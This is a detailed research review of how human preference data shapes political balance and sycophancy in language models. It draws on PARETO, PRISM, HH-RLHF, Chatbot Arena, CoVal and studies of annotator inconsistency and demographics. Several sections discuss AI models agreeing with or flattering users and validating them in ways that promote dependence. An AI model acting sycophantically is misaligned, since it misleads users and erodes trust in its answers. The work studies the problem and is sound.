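In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of the research, which used models released by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than slanted ones. Among slanted answers, though, each party's supporters gave higher ratings to those that slanted their way. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole do not want an AI that echoes their political views.

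That conclusion may be too strong, because participants supplied both the slant ratings and the quality ratings. A reader who agrees with an answer may see no slant in it and also rate it highly, so some of the apparent preference for neutrality may be a preference for agreement. PARETO avoids this problem because GPT-5.4 was instructed to write one-sided and balanced responses, and participants stated their positions before reading them. It also found that people rate responses favouring their own side slightly higher than balanced ones.

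The two studies got different results for Grok. Participants in Hall's later round saw it as the most left-leaning of the major models, whereas the two sides in PARETO gave its default responses almost the same approval. The studies used different questions and may have tested different versions of Grok, but their measures can also give different results for the same response. If both sides find an answer slanted and shallow, its perceived slant will be high, but their approval scores will be close.

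Harrison reports Hall's own reservations about measuring slant through readers. Hall says that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that an answer readers consider neutral may be factually wrong. Words such as "careful consideration" can also make an answer seem more even-handed without improving its arguments, and annotators who reward that impression could teach a model to use such words without arguing any better.

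### The evidence that annotators reward agreement

The idea that preference data encourages sycophancy comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five AI assistants of the time. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), the study also found that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic responses. Later researchers have often repeated this explanation without testing whether other stages of training could be responsible.

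One difficulty is that agreeing with a user is often correct. If somebody writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the better response will usually agree, and an annotator who picks it isn't rewarding flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this by having an AI judge label the user's claims by validity, for example as valid, invalid or contested, and then place each response on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. In a validation exercise, the judge's verdicts on whether a response had agreed inappropriately matched the majority verdict of three human graders in about 92% of 299 cases.

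The researchers, who worked at Meta, applied this method to three public datasets. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response as if they had made the request themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, usually between responses from two models. In Community Alignment, which several of the researchers had helped to create, annotators from five countries chose among four responses.

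The table shows how much more often the chosen response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
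| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is modest. In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and that much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, annotators favoured agreement more strongly on contested moral and interpersonal claims than on valid factual ones, and in HH-RLHF they favoured it about equally for both kinds of claim. A developer who wants balanced responses to contested questions would not consider agreement on contested claims appropriate. Community Alignment shows a much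 smaller effect, but Stray and colleagues note that it contains no political prompts, so this result is little evidence about political questions.

The analysis also doesn't prove that annotators chose responses because they agreed. The more agreeable response may have been warmer, clearer or more helpful. And the category of contested claims doesn't quite match contested questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used it for claims with substantial evidence or expert disagreement on both sides, and labelled claims that rest on faith or values separately.

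Even a modest preference could in principle have a large effect. If a model starts out equally likely to produce either response, a 59% win rate and a $\beta$ of 0.1 would in theory shift the odds to $(0.59/0.41)^{10}$, or about 38 to 1, in favour of agreeing.

In real models, preference training seems to have a much smaller effect than this. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, on three benchmarks. Most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers. Preference training raised it in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

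Two of those four increases were on the benchmark closest to contested questions, in which a model picks one of two positions after a user has described their own beliefs. Preference training raised agreement with the user from 84.8% to 92.0% in Tülu 3 and from 79.6% to 81.8% in OLMo 3, while SmolLM3 stayed at 91.8%. The score counts only responses that reached a clear conclusion, so a shift towards balanced responses would not lower it.

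Other studies have observed more directly that people like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on interpersonal advice in which users clearly preferred an AI that validated them unconditionally. A user seeking such advice has more at stake than someone reading about carbon taxes, because a response that presents the other person's side may suggest that the user behaved badly.

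In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), participants could pick a left-leaning or a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. Most preferred their own side, as in PARETO: 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Because only partisan chatbots were on offer, these results don't show that people would turn down a balanced source.

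### Reasoning and nuance in PRISM conversations

PRISM allows a different kind of test, because its participants wrote their own prompts and scored two to four responses to each. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, analysed 7,960 of its English-language conversations. They used a Google classifier to estimate the probability that each response had qualities such as compassion, curiosity, reasoning and nuance. Nuance is the closest of these to balance, because the classifier's definition of it includes bringing in multiple points of view. Reasoning and nuance tended to occur together, so the researchers multiplied their probabilities and treated the result as a single quality.

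The combination of reasoning and nuance predicted the highest-scoring response better than any other quality. Its fitted coefficient was 1.036, so raising the measure from 0 to 1 would multiply the odds of coming first by $e^{1.036}$, or about 2.8. A rise of 0.1 would increase the odds by about 11%. (The paper gives 18% because it divides the full effect by ten instead of compounding.) With the same correction, the increase was about 8% when participants talked about whatever they liked, 14% when they talked about their values and 16% when they chose a controversial topic. People therefore seem to have valued reasoning and nuance most in the conversations where balance was most likely to matter.

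Kyrychenko and colleagues compared participants who thought it important for an AI model to reflect their values or cultural perspectives with participants who thought it less important. The first group rated reasoning and nuance lower and curiosity higher. The lower rating shows a weaker preference, but it does not mean that they disliked nuance. Because the measure combines nuance with reasoning, it is also unclear whether they minded hearing other viewpoints or just cared less for long explanations.

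PRISM also contains a real example of average ratings and choices conflicting. Overall, more toxic responses got lower average scores but were more likely to come first, once the researchers had controlled for other qualities. The increase in first places was clear only in conversations about controversial topics. Toxicity would therefore look popular in a dataset that kept only the winning responses, but unpopular in one that kept all the scores. The same could happen with one-sided responses if a minority strongly likes them.

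### Why people can like both balance and agreement

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because PARETO found both preferences in the same people. Participants approved of balanced responses almost as much as responses that argued for their own side, and strongly preferred either to a response that argued for the other side. For example, someone who supports letting AI systems select targets will find her own case in a balanced response, along with one she rejects, while a response for the other side only tells her she is wrong.

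Whether preference data favours agreement depends partly on which responses annotators compare. The scale that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used runs from a strong challenge to an explicit endorsement, with neutral responses in between. An annotator who picks a supportive response over a challenging one might have chosen a balanced one if it had been offered. A developer could collect thousands of such comparisons and conclude that people want agreement, when many of them mainly wanted to avoid being contradicted.

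The two kinds of study also measure agreement with different people. PARETO compares a response with the reader's own position, while the sycophancy analysis compares it with a claim in the prompt. In Chatbot Arena, the voter usually wrote the prompt, so the voter's position and the claim will often match. They can differ when an annotator judges someone else's conversation. An annotator who opposes AI target selection may reject a response that flatters a supporter, and her choice would look like a vote against sycophancy even if she simply wanted the response to agree with her.

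People may also rate answers differently when they wrote the prompt themselves. PARETO participants judged answers to strangers' questions and may have tried to be impartial. Chatbot Arena users judge answers to questions they care about, and they showed the strongest preference for agreement on moral and interpersonal claims, whether contested or invalid. PRISM complicates this explanation, since its participants also wrote their own prompts and still favoured reasoning and nuance on controversial topics. But a response can be well reasoned and mention several points of view while still supporting the user's.

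The public datasets don't allow a direct test. PARETO records people's positions on an issue but not their choices between responses, while HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena record choices but not positions. An experiment could instead ask people for their position, let them write their own prompt, and have them choose between a balanced response and one that agrees with them.

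## The reasons behind the choices, and how stable the choices are

Most preference data records which response an annotator chose but not why. Stray and colleagues collected comments from PARETO participants, but each participant read only one response per issue. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked four responses to the same prompt, explained their rankings and rated criteria for a good response. The company wanted to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released the criteria as a dataset and tested whether they predicted people's rankings.

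The reasons annotators give can show what they mean by a balanced answer, but those reasons are a poor guide for training if the same annotator would have chosen differently on another day.

### Who took part and what they chose

The participants lived in 19 countries. Of the 1,012 people in the released data, 362 lived in the United States, 142 in Mexico, 136 in South Africa and 117 in the Netherlands, compared with 38 in India and 10 in Japan. Everyone had to read English, though they could write their explanations in their native language. English readers in Mexico or Chile have probably followed more American political debate than most people there, so the number of countries may overstate the range of political views.

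OpenAI generated prompts on subjects where the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion, along with responses that reflected different opinions. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10. Negative ratings marked what the model should avoid, positive ratings marked what it should do, and the size of the rating showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write their own criteria, but nobody else rated those.

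Unlike PARETO, this data shows how the same person ranked balanced and one-sided responses. One prompt was about whether people should stop eating beef. The balanced response listed environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and left the decision to the reader. Of the other three, one argued for individual freedom, one for beef's place in cultural traditions, and one for giving up beef because cows suffer. Of the 14 people who ranked the responses, seven put the balanced one first, one tied it with the response about freedom, and five preferred the response about freedom. Twelve put the case for giving up beef last or joint last.

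The explanations suggest that some participants considered the response about freedom neutral, and one called it "the most balanced approach". But the response stated that people's freedom to choose their food came before environmental and ethical concerns, which is a moral position. Someone who believes that eating beef wrongs animals would be unlikely to call it balanced.

The same 14 people also ranked responses to the question of whether illegal immigrants take jobs from citizens, and again seven put the balanced response first. The other three responses all rejected the idea, on cosmopolitan, libertarian and Marxist grounds. One participant called the Marxist response "great" and "balanced". No response argued that immigrants do take citizens' jobs, so the balanced response was the closest option for anyone who thought they do. Reward model training would count such a choice as a preference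 for balance. These are two prompts out of more than a thousand, so they can't show how often either thing happens.

### Reducing thirteen criteria to four

Hitzig and colleagues released two versions of the criteria. The full version keeps every criterion they considered usable, about 15 per prompt on average, including ones that contradict each other. The core version has at most four per prompt. The researchers produced it by using a language model and human review to rewrite every criterion as something a model should do, merge duplicates, and pick the highest-rated criteria that were compatible.

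One prompt asked whether universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the US economy. Its full version has 13 criteria, four of which are about balance.

| Criterion in the full version | What happened in the core version |
|---|---|
| Present arguments for and against, so that users can reach their own conclusion | Kept |
| Give the positives and negatives in detail, so that the response can reach its conclusion | Kept the pros and cons, but left the conclusion to the user |
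| Stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence either way | Dropped the exception for overwhelming evidence |
| Take a clear, one-sided stance instead of giving a purely balanced summary | Absent |

The other three core criteria require the model to cite statistics and real trials, to avoid implying that poorer people are lazy, and to discuss the effect on people's incentive to work. A response that argued for one side could satisfy all three, miss only the criterion on pros and cons, and score 75%.

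Dropping the exception for overwhelming evidence could create false balance. At least one participant wanted the model to take a side if the evidence was strong enough, but the core version calls for pros and cons whatever the evidence shows. The published example gives only the sign of each criterion's average rating, so we can't tell how many participants wanted a clear stance, or how strongly. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives in their pool, because it favours the strongest signals.

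Participants did not want neutrality on every subject. In another prompt, a manager who considered women too emotional to lead wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. The full version includes a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone, both of which had positive average ratings. The core version includes neither, but it tells the model to challenge sexist stereotypes.

In another example, a parent wants to discuss "our beliefs on being gay" with a child, and the core criteria for the response seem to conflict. One requires it to stay neutral and avoid personal opinions. Another requires it to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which many religious parents would not consider neutral. The published scoring gives the chat version of GPT-5 full marks on both, although its response left a blank for the parent's own belief and said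 nothing about moral legitimacy. Readers can see this problem because the rubric is written down, but a reward model's score would have hidden it.

### How well the criteria predict people's rankings

Hitzig and colleagues turned each list of criteria into a score. For the core version, the score is simply the fraction of criteria that a response satisfies. For the full version, they add up

$$\sum_{i\ \text{satisfied}} \bar{w}_i \, n_i^{1/4},$$

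where $\bar{w}_i$ is the average rating of criterion $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of people who rated it, and then divide by the highest achievable total. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it is worth 5 × 2 = 10 before this division. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 is also worth 10. The full version therefore preserves minority views partly by giving a single enthusiastic participant a lot of weight.

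To test the scores, the researchers recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. Each participant ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts, drawn from a set of 140. One response was the original crowd's favourite, another was a rewrite of it that incorporated some of the criteria, and the third was a rewrite for general helpfulness and clarity. When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60% of the time.

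The scores matched the crowd's average ranking better. They ordered 75% of pairs the same way in the full version and 76% in the core version. Averaging hides disagreement, which makes the crowd easier to predict than its members. If 60% of people preferred A to B in every pair, a score that always favoured A would match the crowd perfectly but contradict 40% of the people.

A result in the appendix is more relevant to contested questions. On the four original responses, the scores matched the crowd's ordering in only 61% of pairs for the full version and 58% for the core version, where guessing would give 50%. Those responses represented different opinions, while the later test compared three versions of the same favourite. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly because the original responses had a wider range of scores. But they also found that people's choices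 were easier to predict when the gap in scores was larger, so the wider range should have made the original choices easier to predict.

One plausible explanation is that the criteria are better for describing how to improve an answer than for explaining why people choose one opinion over another. Participants gave their reasons after they had ranked the responses, and may not have known exactly what influenced them. The ready-made criteria could also have prompted reasons that participants had not considered while ranking.

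### What OpenAI did with the results

OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Model Spec and rank the same responses that participants had ranked. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on principles such as fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

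The study never asked participants to read the Model Spec, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that they endorsed it. The figure also depends on how GPT-5 interpreted the rules, which OpenAI admits leave a lot open. Earlier training on data related to human preferences had probably influenced that interpretation. If GPT-5 tends to favour the kind of response annotators like, it would agree with participants fairly often whatever the rules were.

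The researchers looked for possible changes to the rules in two ways. In one, a reasoning model searched for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought GPT-5's ranking closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher read the participants' explanations and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the explanations supported those proposals. Some proposals clarified the text where participants already agreed with the principle, and others would have changed the principle itself.

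After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others, and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The reviewers considered risks that participants had no reason to think about, such as whether looser rules would enable mass manipulation. Someone who likes a persuasive political message may not consider what would happen if a campaign sent out a million versions, each tailored to its reader. These risks are a reasonable objection to following the rankings directly, but they left the company to decide what to do where the public disagreed with its rules. OpenAI also did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

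### Whether a recorded choice is a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often don't have preferences to discover, although the collective alignment study assumed that its participants did. They draw on work from the 1960s by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found little relation between them on several issues. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

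The paper distinguishes non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference gives some information about what a person values, but it may change with the wording or context.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent.

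The corresponding figure for PluriHarms is 36%, but that includes pairs in which one prompt was more harmful than the other. Among 281 cases where the two prompts meant the same thing, ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a rating of 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

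The researchers applied a stricter test to 44 of the inconsistent cases in PRISM, in which the prompt, response and model were identical. In one case, a person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as misunderstandings or carelessness, and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

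Non-attitudes may be less common on contested questions than the paper suggests. All 25 involved small talk, such as greetings, or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases concerned values, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and the other as the unsettled view. One annotator, for example, gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model 87 points one time and 54 another. The annotator may have been thinking of the answer's fairness the first time and its evasiveness the second. PRISM participants also scored several responses to a prompt together, so some of these changes may reflect the other responses on the screen.

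### What removing inconsistent annotators does

The best-known result in the paper is that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by type of harm and calculated, for annotator $a$ and theme $t$,

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{expected variance of } a\text{'s ratings in random groups of the same size}}.$$

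A value near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as among prompts picked at random. The researchers split the annotators at the median into a consistent half and an inconsistent half. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority's verdict. Compared with samples from the whole pool, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Some changes could occur by chance when five people vote on borderline prompts.

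The measure can also penalise careful annotators. Someone who rates every prompt about weapons 80 and every prompt about fraud 20 gets a perfect score for consistency, because their ratings never vary within a theme. An annotator who distinguishes a mild question about weapons from a dangerous one appears less consistent. Variation within a theme may therefore reflect attention to detail, which a developer would want to keep.

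The consistent half of annotators also rated prompts as more harmful, averaging 13.2 points higher than the inconsistent half, so removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by roughly half that amount. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. It also means that a filter for data quality disproportionately removes permissive annotators. Demographic and ideological variables explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter would not obviously exclude a particular social group, but it would still change which opinions prevail. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

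### Question format and the annotator's state

People can also judge responses differently when asked to choose between them instead of rating them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Each person rated responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better response in each pair or said that neither was better.

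The same annotator gave the same result under both methods for only 60% of pairs. In another 28%, the annotator preferred one response under one method and had no preference under the other. In the remaining 12%, the preference reversed. Two different people making the direct choice agreed about as often, on 59% of pairs.

Format may not account for all of this, because the annotators did the two tasks at different times and might have changed their minds anyway. A five-point scale also produces many ties. But the pairs that caused strong disagreement also differed between the formats, with only about 25% overlap. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that how hard a pair is to judge depends more on how researchers ask than on the pair itself. Their prompts covered general helpfulness and harmlessness, so the result may not hold for contested questions, where people often already know their position.

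In CoVal, participants ranked the responses once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world. The number who put the balanced response first or joint first was higher in the ranking for the world, at 11 of 14 rather than 8 for beef, and 10 of 14 rather than 7 for immigration. The numbers are tiny and the same people answered both prompts, but the direction fits PARETO, where balanced responses did better on fairness than on approval. A developer could get more support for balance from the same annotators just by asking them to consider other people.

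An annotator's mood or tiredness might matter as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distressing material could change what annotators reward. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model, each response has a score that depends on the annotator's state $s$, and the recorded win rate is an average over all states:

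$$\bar{P}(A \text{ beats } B) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[\sigma\bigl(r(A \mid s) - r(B \mid s)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Suppose rested annotators choose a balanced response over a one-sided one 60% of the time, and exhausted annotators do so 45% of the time. If half the judgements come from exhausted annotators, the overall win rate is 52.5%, and the gap in reward falls from about 0.41 to 0.10. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions would not correct this, because a large dataset averages out random changes of mood but not the effect of long shifts that push many annotators in the same direction.

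For now, this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, with less direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses. Preference datasets rarely record breaks, workload or what an annotator saw earlier, so people outside the companies cannot easily check whether tired annotators favour balance less, as in the example, or more.

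### When inconsistency is ambivalence

An annotator who changes her answer may be torn. She might believe both that AI target selection could save civilians and that only a person should decide to kill. If she has just read about a soldier's fatal mistake, she may prefer the answer that favours AI target selection. A week later, thinking about who would take the blame, she may prefer the answer that opposes it. Both choices reflect something she cares about. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this. They say that if an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A and train on it.

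Asking annotators to judge the same pair twice is also a less reliable way to spot carelessness when some of them are ambivalent. Annotators who are torn but choose A 70% of the time will repeat their choices no more often than careless ones with the same 70% split. Adding some easy pairs would help, because careless annotators will sometimes get even those wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist even among annotators who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently, which suggests that carelessness does not fully explain them.

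The distinction matters because removing everyone who wavers would leave only the annotators with the firmest views. On a question such as abortion or AI target selection, they may also be the least willing to accept a response that includes the other side. Nobody has tested this on balanced and one-sided responses, but the possibility is a reason to give ambivalent annotators less weight rather than exclude them, or to ask them for their reasons.

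Checking whether annotators answer consistently need not be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeated items would still miss an annotator who always treats a defence of personal choice as neutral, as some participants did with the response about beef, because that annotator could give the same answer every time.

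## Who the annotators are, and who selects and instructs them

Repeating items can show whether annotators answer consistently, but not whether their views resemble anyone else's. Careful annotators who share one outlook on a contested question will produce consistent data that favours that outlook. A group can dominate preference data in at least five ways, and counting how many annotators belong to each group checks only one of them.

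### Five kinds of dominance

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses to the prompt about letting AI systems select targets, and 60 of them oppose the idea while 40 support it. Opponents are the majority by headcount. But if each supporter judges 30 pairs of responses and each opponent judges 10, supporters supply 1,200 of the 1,800 judgements and so have the larger label share. Label share matters more than headcount for training because reward models learn from judgements.

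Developers often test applicants before hiring them, which can also let one group dominate. If the test includes political responses that the developer has already marked as acceptable or unacceptable, applicants who share the developer's views are more likely to pass. Those hired may agree about politics even if they differ in age and nationality.

Consistency can have a similar effect. Suppose both sides have the same number of people and supply the same number of judgements. Opponents of AI target selection choose the response against it 90% of the time, while supporters, who are less sure, choose the response in favour only 60% of the time. The response against it then wins 65% of comparisons (the average of 90% and 40%).

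The people who choose the prompts, generate the responses and write the instructions can influence the result before annotators compare any responses. If every response about autonomous weapons recommends human control, annotators who want less of it cannot choose one that reflects their view. If the instructions require annotators to reject any response that endorses these weapons, supporters who follow the instructions will produce the same data as opponents.

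A developer could recruit 50 supporters and 50 opponents and still let one side dominate in any of the other four ways. Published figures on annotators mostly cover headcount, with some on label share.

### The documented pools

In *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) compared their participants with those who contributed to earlier datasets. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) created the Community Alignment dataset at Meta and described its annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The table combines figures from both papers and also includes OpenAssistant, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which volunteers played both the user and the assistant.

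| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | OpenAssistant | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 40; 19 answered a survey | 28 main annotators | About 13,500; 270 answered a survey | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17%, others 39% | US 100% | No figures | Born in 75 countries; 42% in the US or UK | India 33%, Brazil 20%, US 19%, Italy 15%, France 14% |
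| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | Median age 26 | 50% | 56% |
| Sex | 47% men, 42% women | 54% men, 46% women | 89% men | 50% men, 48% women | 59% men, 38% women |
| Completed higher education | 89% | 71% | No figures | 59% | 78% |
| Politics | No figures | No figures | No figures | No figures | 27% left, 16% right |
| Concentration of labels | No figures | 28 people gave over 80% | A few people gave most | Median of 19 comparisons each | Median of 67 comparisons each |

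The percentages for InstructGPT come from very few annotators, so 22% is about four people. They still show that an American company's annotators need not be American. The age and sex figures for OpenAssistant's volunteers come from survey respondents whom the project recruited through Discord, a chat platform, and these respondents may not resemble the other volunteers.

Anthropic's early data shows why it matters what share of the labels each annotator supplies. HH-RLHF contains about 169,000 comparisons, so if the 28 main annotators supplied 80% of them, each made nearly 5,000 on average. All 28 lived in the United States and none was over 54. The total number of annotators is less clear. Zhang and colleagues give it as 115, but Kirk and colleagues give 115 as the number of survey respondents, out of 324 people, for a related Anthropic dataset.

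Annotators share the work more evenly in the newer datasets. Those in Community Alignment made about 65 comparisons on average, close to the median of 67, so a few people cannot have supplied most of the data. However, the most active annotator completed 249 conversations, compared with a median of 26, so that person's opinions count nearly ten times as much as a typical annotator's unless researchers correct for the imbalance.

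PRISM also has a narrower reach than one might expect from its 75 countries. Kirk and colleagues recruited samples in the US and the UK to match each country's census on age, sex and ethnicity, and opened smaller studies in 33 other countries. All participants had to be fluent in English, and 65% were white. Of the 50 people born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel, and only 31 of the 1,500 participants were Muslim. Kirk and colleagues point out that this makeup matters because the conflict between Israel and Palestine was a major topic in the conversations.

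### Why representative pools are hard to build

Meta's researchers, who described their problems in unusual detail, wanted annotators in each country to resemble the people there who use generative AI. That choice gives less weight to people who don't use AI but may be affected by it. The recruiting company could usually invite the right mix of people, but those who accepted and finished the work were a different mix. In India, 69% were men. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call.

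All the instructions were in English, and even annotators who had read the responses in Hindi or Portuguese had to explain their choices in English so that managers could check their work. Zhang and colleagues think the need for English made it harder to recruit people with less education. They held a second round of recruitment for under-represented groups, then selected a subset of 2,215 annotators whose mix of age, sex and ethnicity was close to the target in each country. They could not also balance the subset by education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative.

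Demographic balancing can leave a sample politically unbalanced. Among all the American annotators, 33% described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. In the American subset balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, the figures are 34% and 15%, a slightly larger gap. A developer who used such a subset to train answers about abortion or gun control would rely on about twice as many people on the left as on the right.

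These are research datasets, and developers say much less about the annotators behind their current commercial models. Kirk and colleagues describe human feedback as increasingly siloed within companies. OpenAI did publish the countries of CoVal's participants, but they took part in a public consultation, and there is no evidence that the company's regular annotators resemble them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published tests of political bias assess finished models and give no breakdown of the people whose comparisons trained them. The figures for InstructGPT and HH-RLHF are therefore still among the best available on developers' own annotators, although they describe a few dozen people who worked several years ago.

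### Who raises which topics

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so its data shows which subjects different people bring to a chatbot. Each person had about six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community, culture or country would disagree on. Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening prompts by meaning, which sorted 70% of them into 22 topics. They also estimated how well a participant's age, sex, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted each topic, after allowing for the type of conversation.

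Most of the 638 possible links between a group and a topic were not statistically significant, but 73 were, far more than the six or so expected by chance at the threshold used. Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to discuss gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and non-binary people's share of the prompts on that topic was three times their share of the sample. People over 55 asked more about elections than those under 25, and black participants talked less about climate change than white participants did. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from almost every other region.

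Still, very different people wrote many of the same prompts. Fourteen participants asked, in almost the same words, what the model thought about abortion. They came from four regions, eight or nine were non-white, and about 30% were Christian. Another 14, half of them religious, asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that in 84% of clusters of nearly identical prompts, the participants' backgrounds were no more uniform than they would be in random groups of the same size.

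Even moderate differences in the topics participants raise affect preference data, because in PRISM the person who writes a prompt also scores the responses. About 23% of participants were born in the United States, but they wrote a larger share of the prompts about abortion, so they also supplied a larger share of the scores on that subject. The mix of people scoring answers on a contested question can therefore differ from the mix in the whole dataset. For the same reason, if a reward model were trained on these conversations, its scores on the conflict between Israel and Palestine would come partly from people in Israel and hardly at all from Palestinians. Participants elsewhere also discussed the conflict and expressed a wide range of views, but their views are not a substitute for those of the people who live with it.

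Other datasets give annotators less choice of topic. For Community Alignment, Meta's researchers had a Llama model write 1,146 opening prompts and told it to avoid subjects including politics, misinformation, and human and civil rights. This explains why Stray and colleagues say the dataset has no political prompts. However, annotators also started their own conversations, and the instructions encouraged them to write about something important to them, such as religion, politics or culture. The dataset may therefore contain some contested questions, but not among the ready-made prompts, which researchers used to compare how different people judged the same responses.

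### Whose preferences a small group would satisfy

Kirk and colleagues also asked what would happen if one group chose a language model for everyone. They drew random juries of up to 100 people from PRISM's American sample. Each jury $s$ picked whichever of the 21 models in the study had the highest average score from its members:

$$i^*(s) = \arg\max_i \ \bar{r}_s(i),$$

where $\bar{r}_s(i)$ is the jury's average score for model $i$. The researchers then looked up how a wider group $p$ had scored the winner, $\bar{r}_p(i^*)$, and repeated the exercise many times for each kind of jury.

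Juries of ten often picked a model that Americans in general liked less, while juries of 100 rarely did. When all 100 jurors were men, the winning model was worse, both for everyone else and for the sample overall, than when the jurors came from the whole sample. "Worse" here means that the mixed jury's choice was at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction.

All-white juries chose models that the American sample as a whole liked slightly more than the mixed juries' choices, but that non-white participants liked less. White people were the majority of the sample, so their gains outweighed other participants' losses in the average. A developer who looked only at the average score would have concluded that the all-white jury was an improvement.

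No group of annotators could have picked a model that pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the US was chosen in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, usually alongside three other models.

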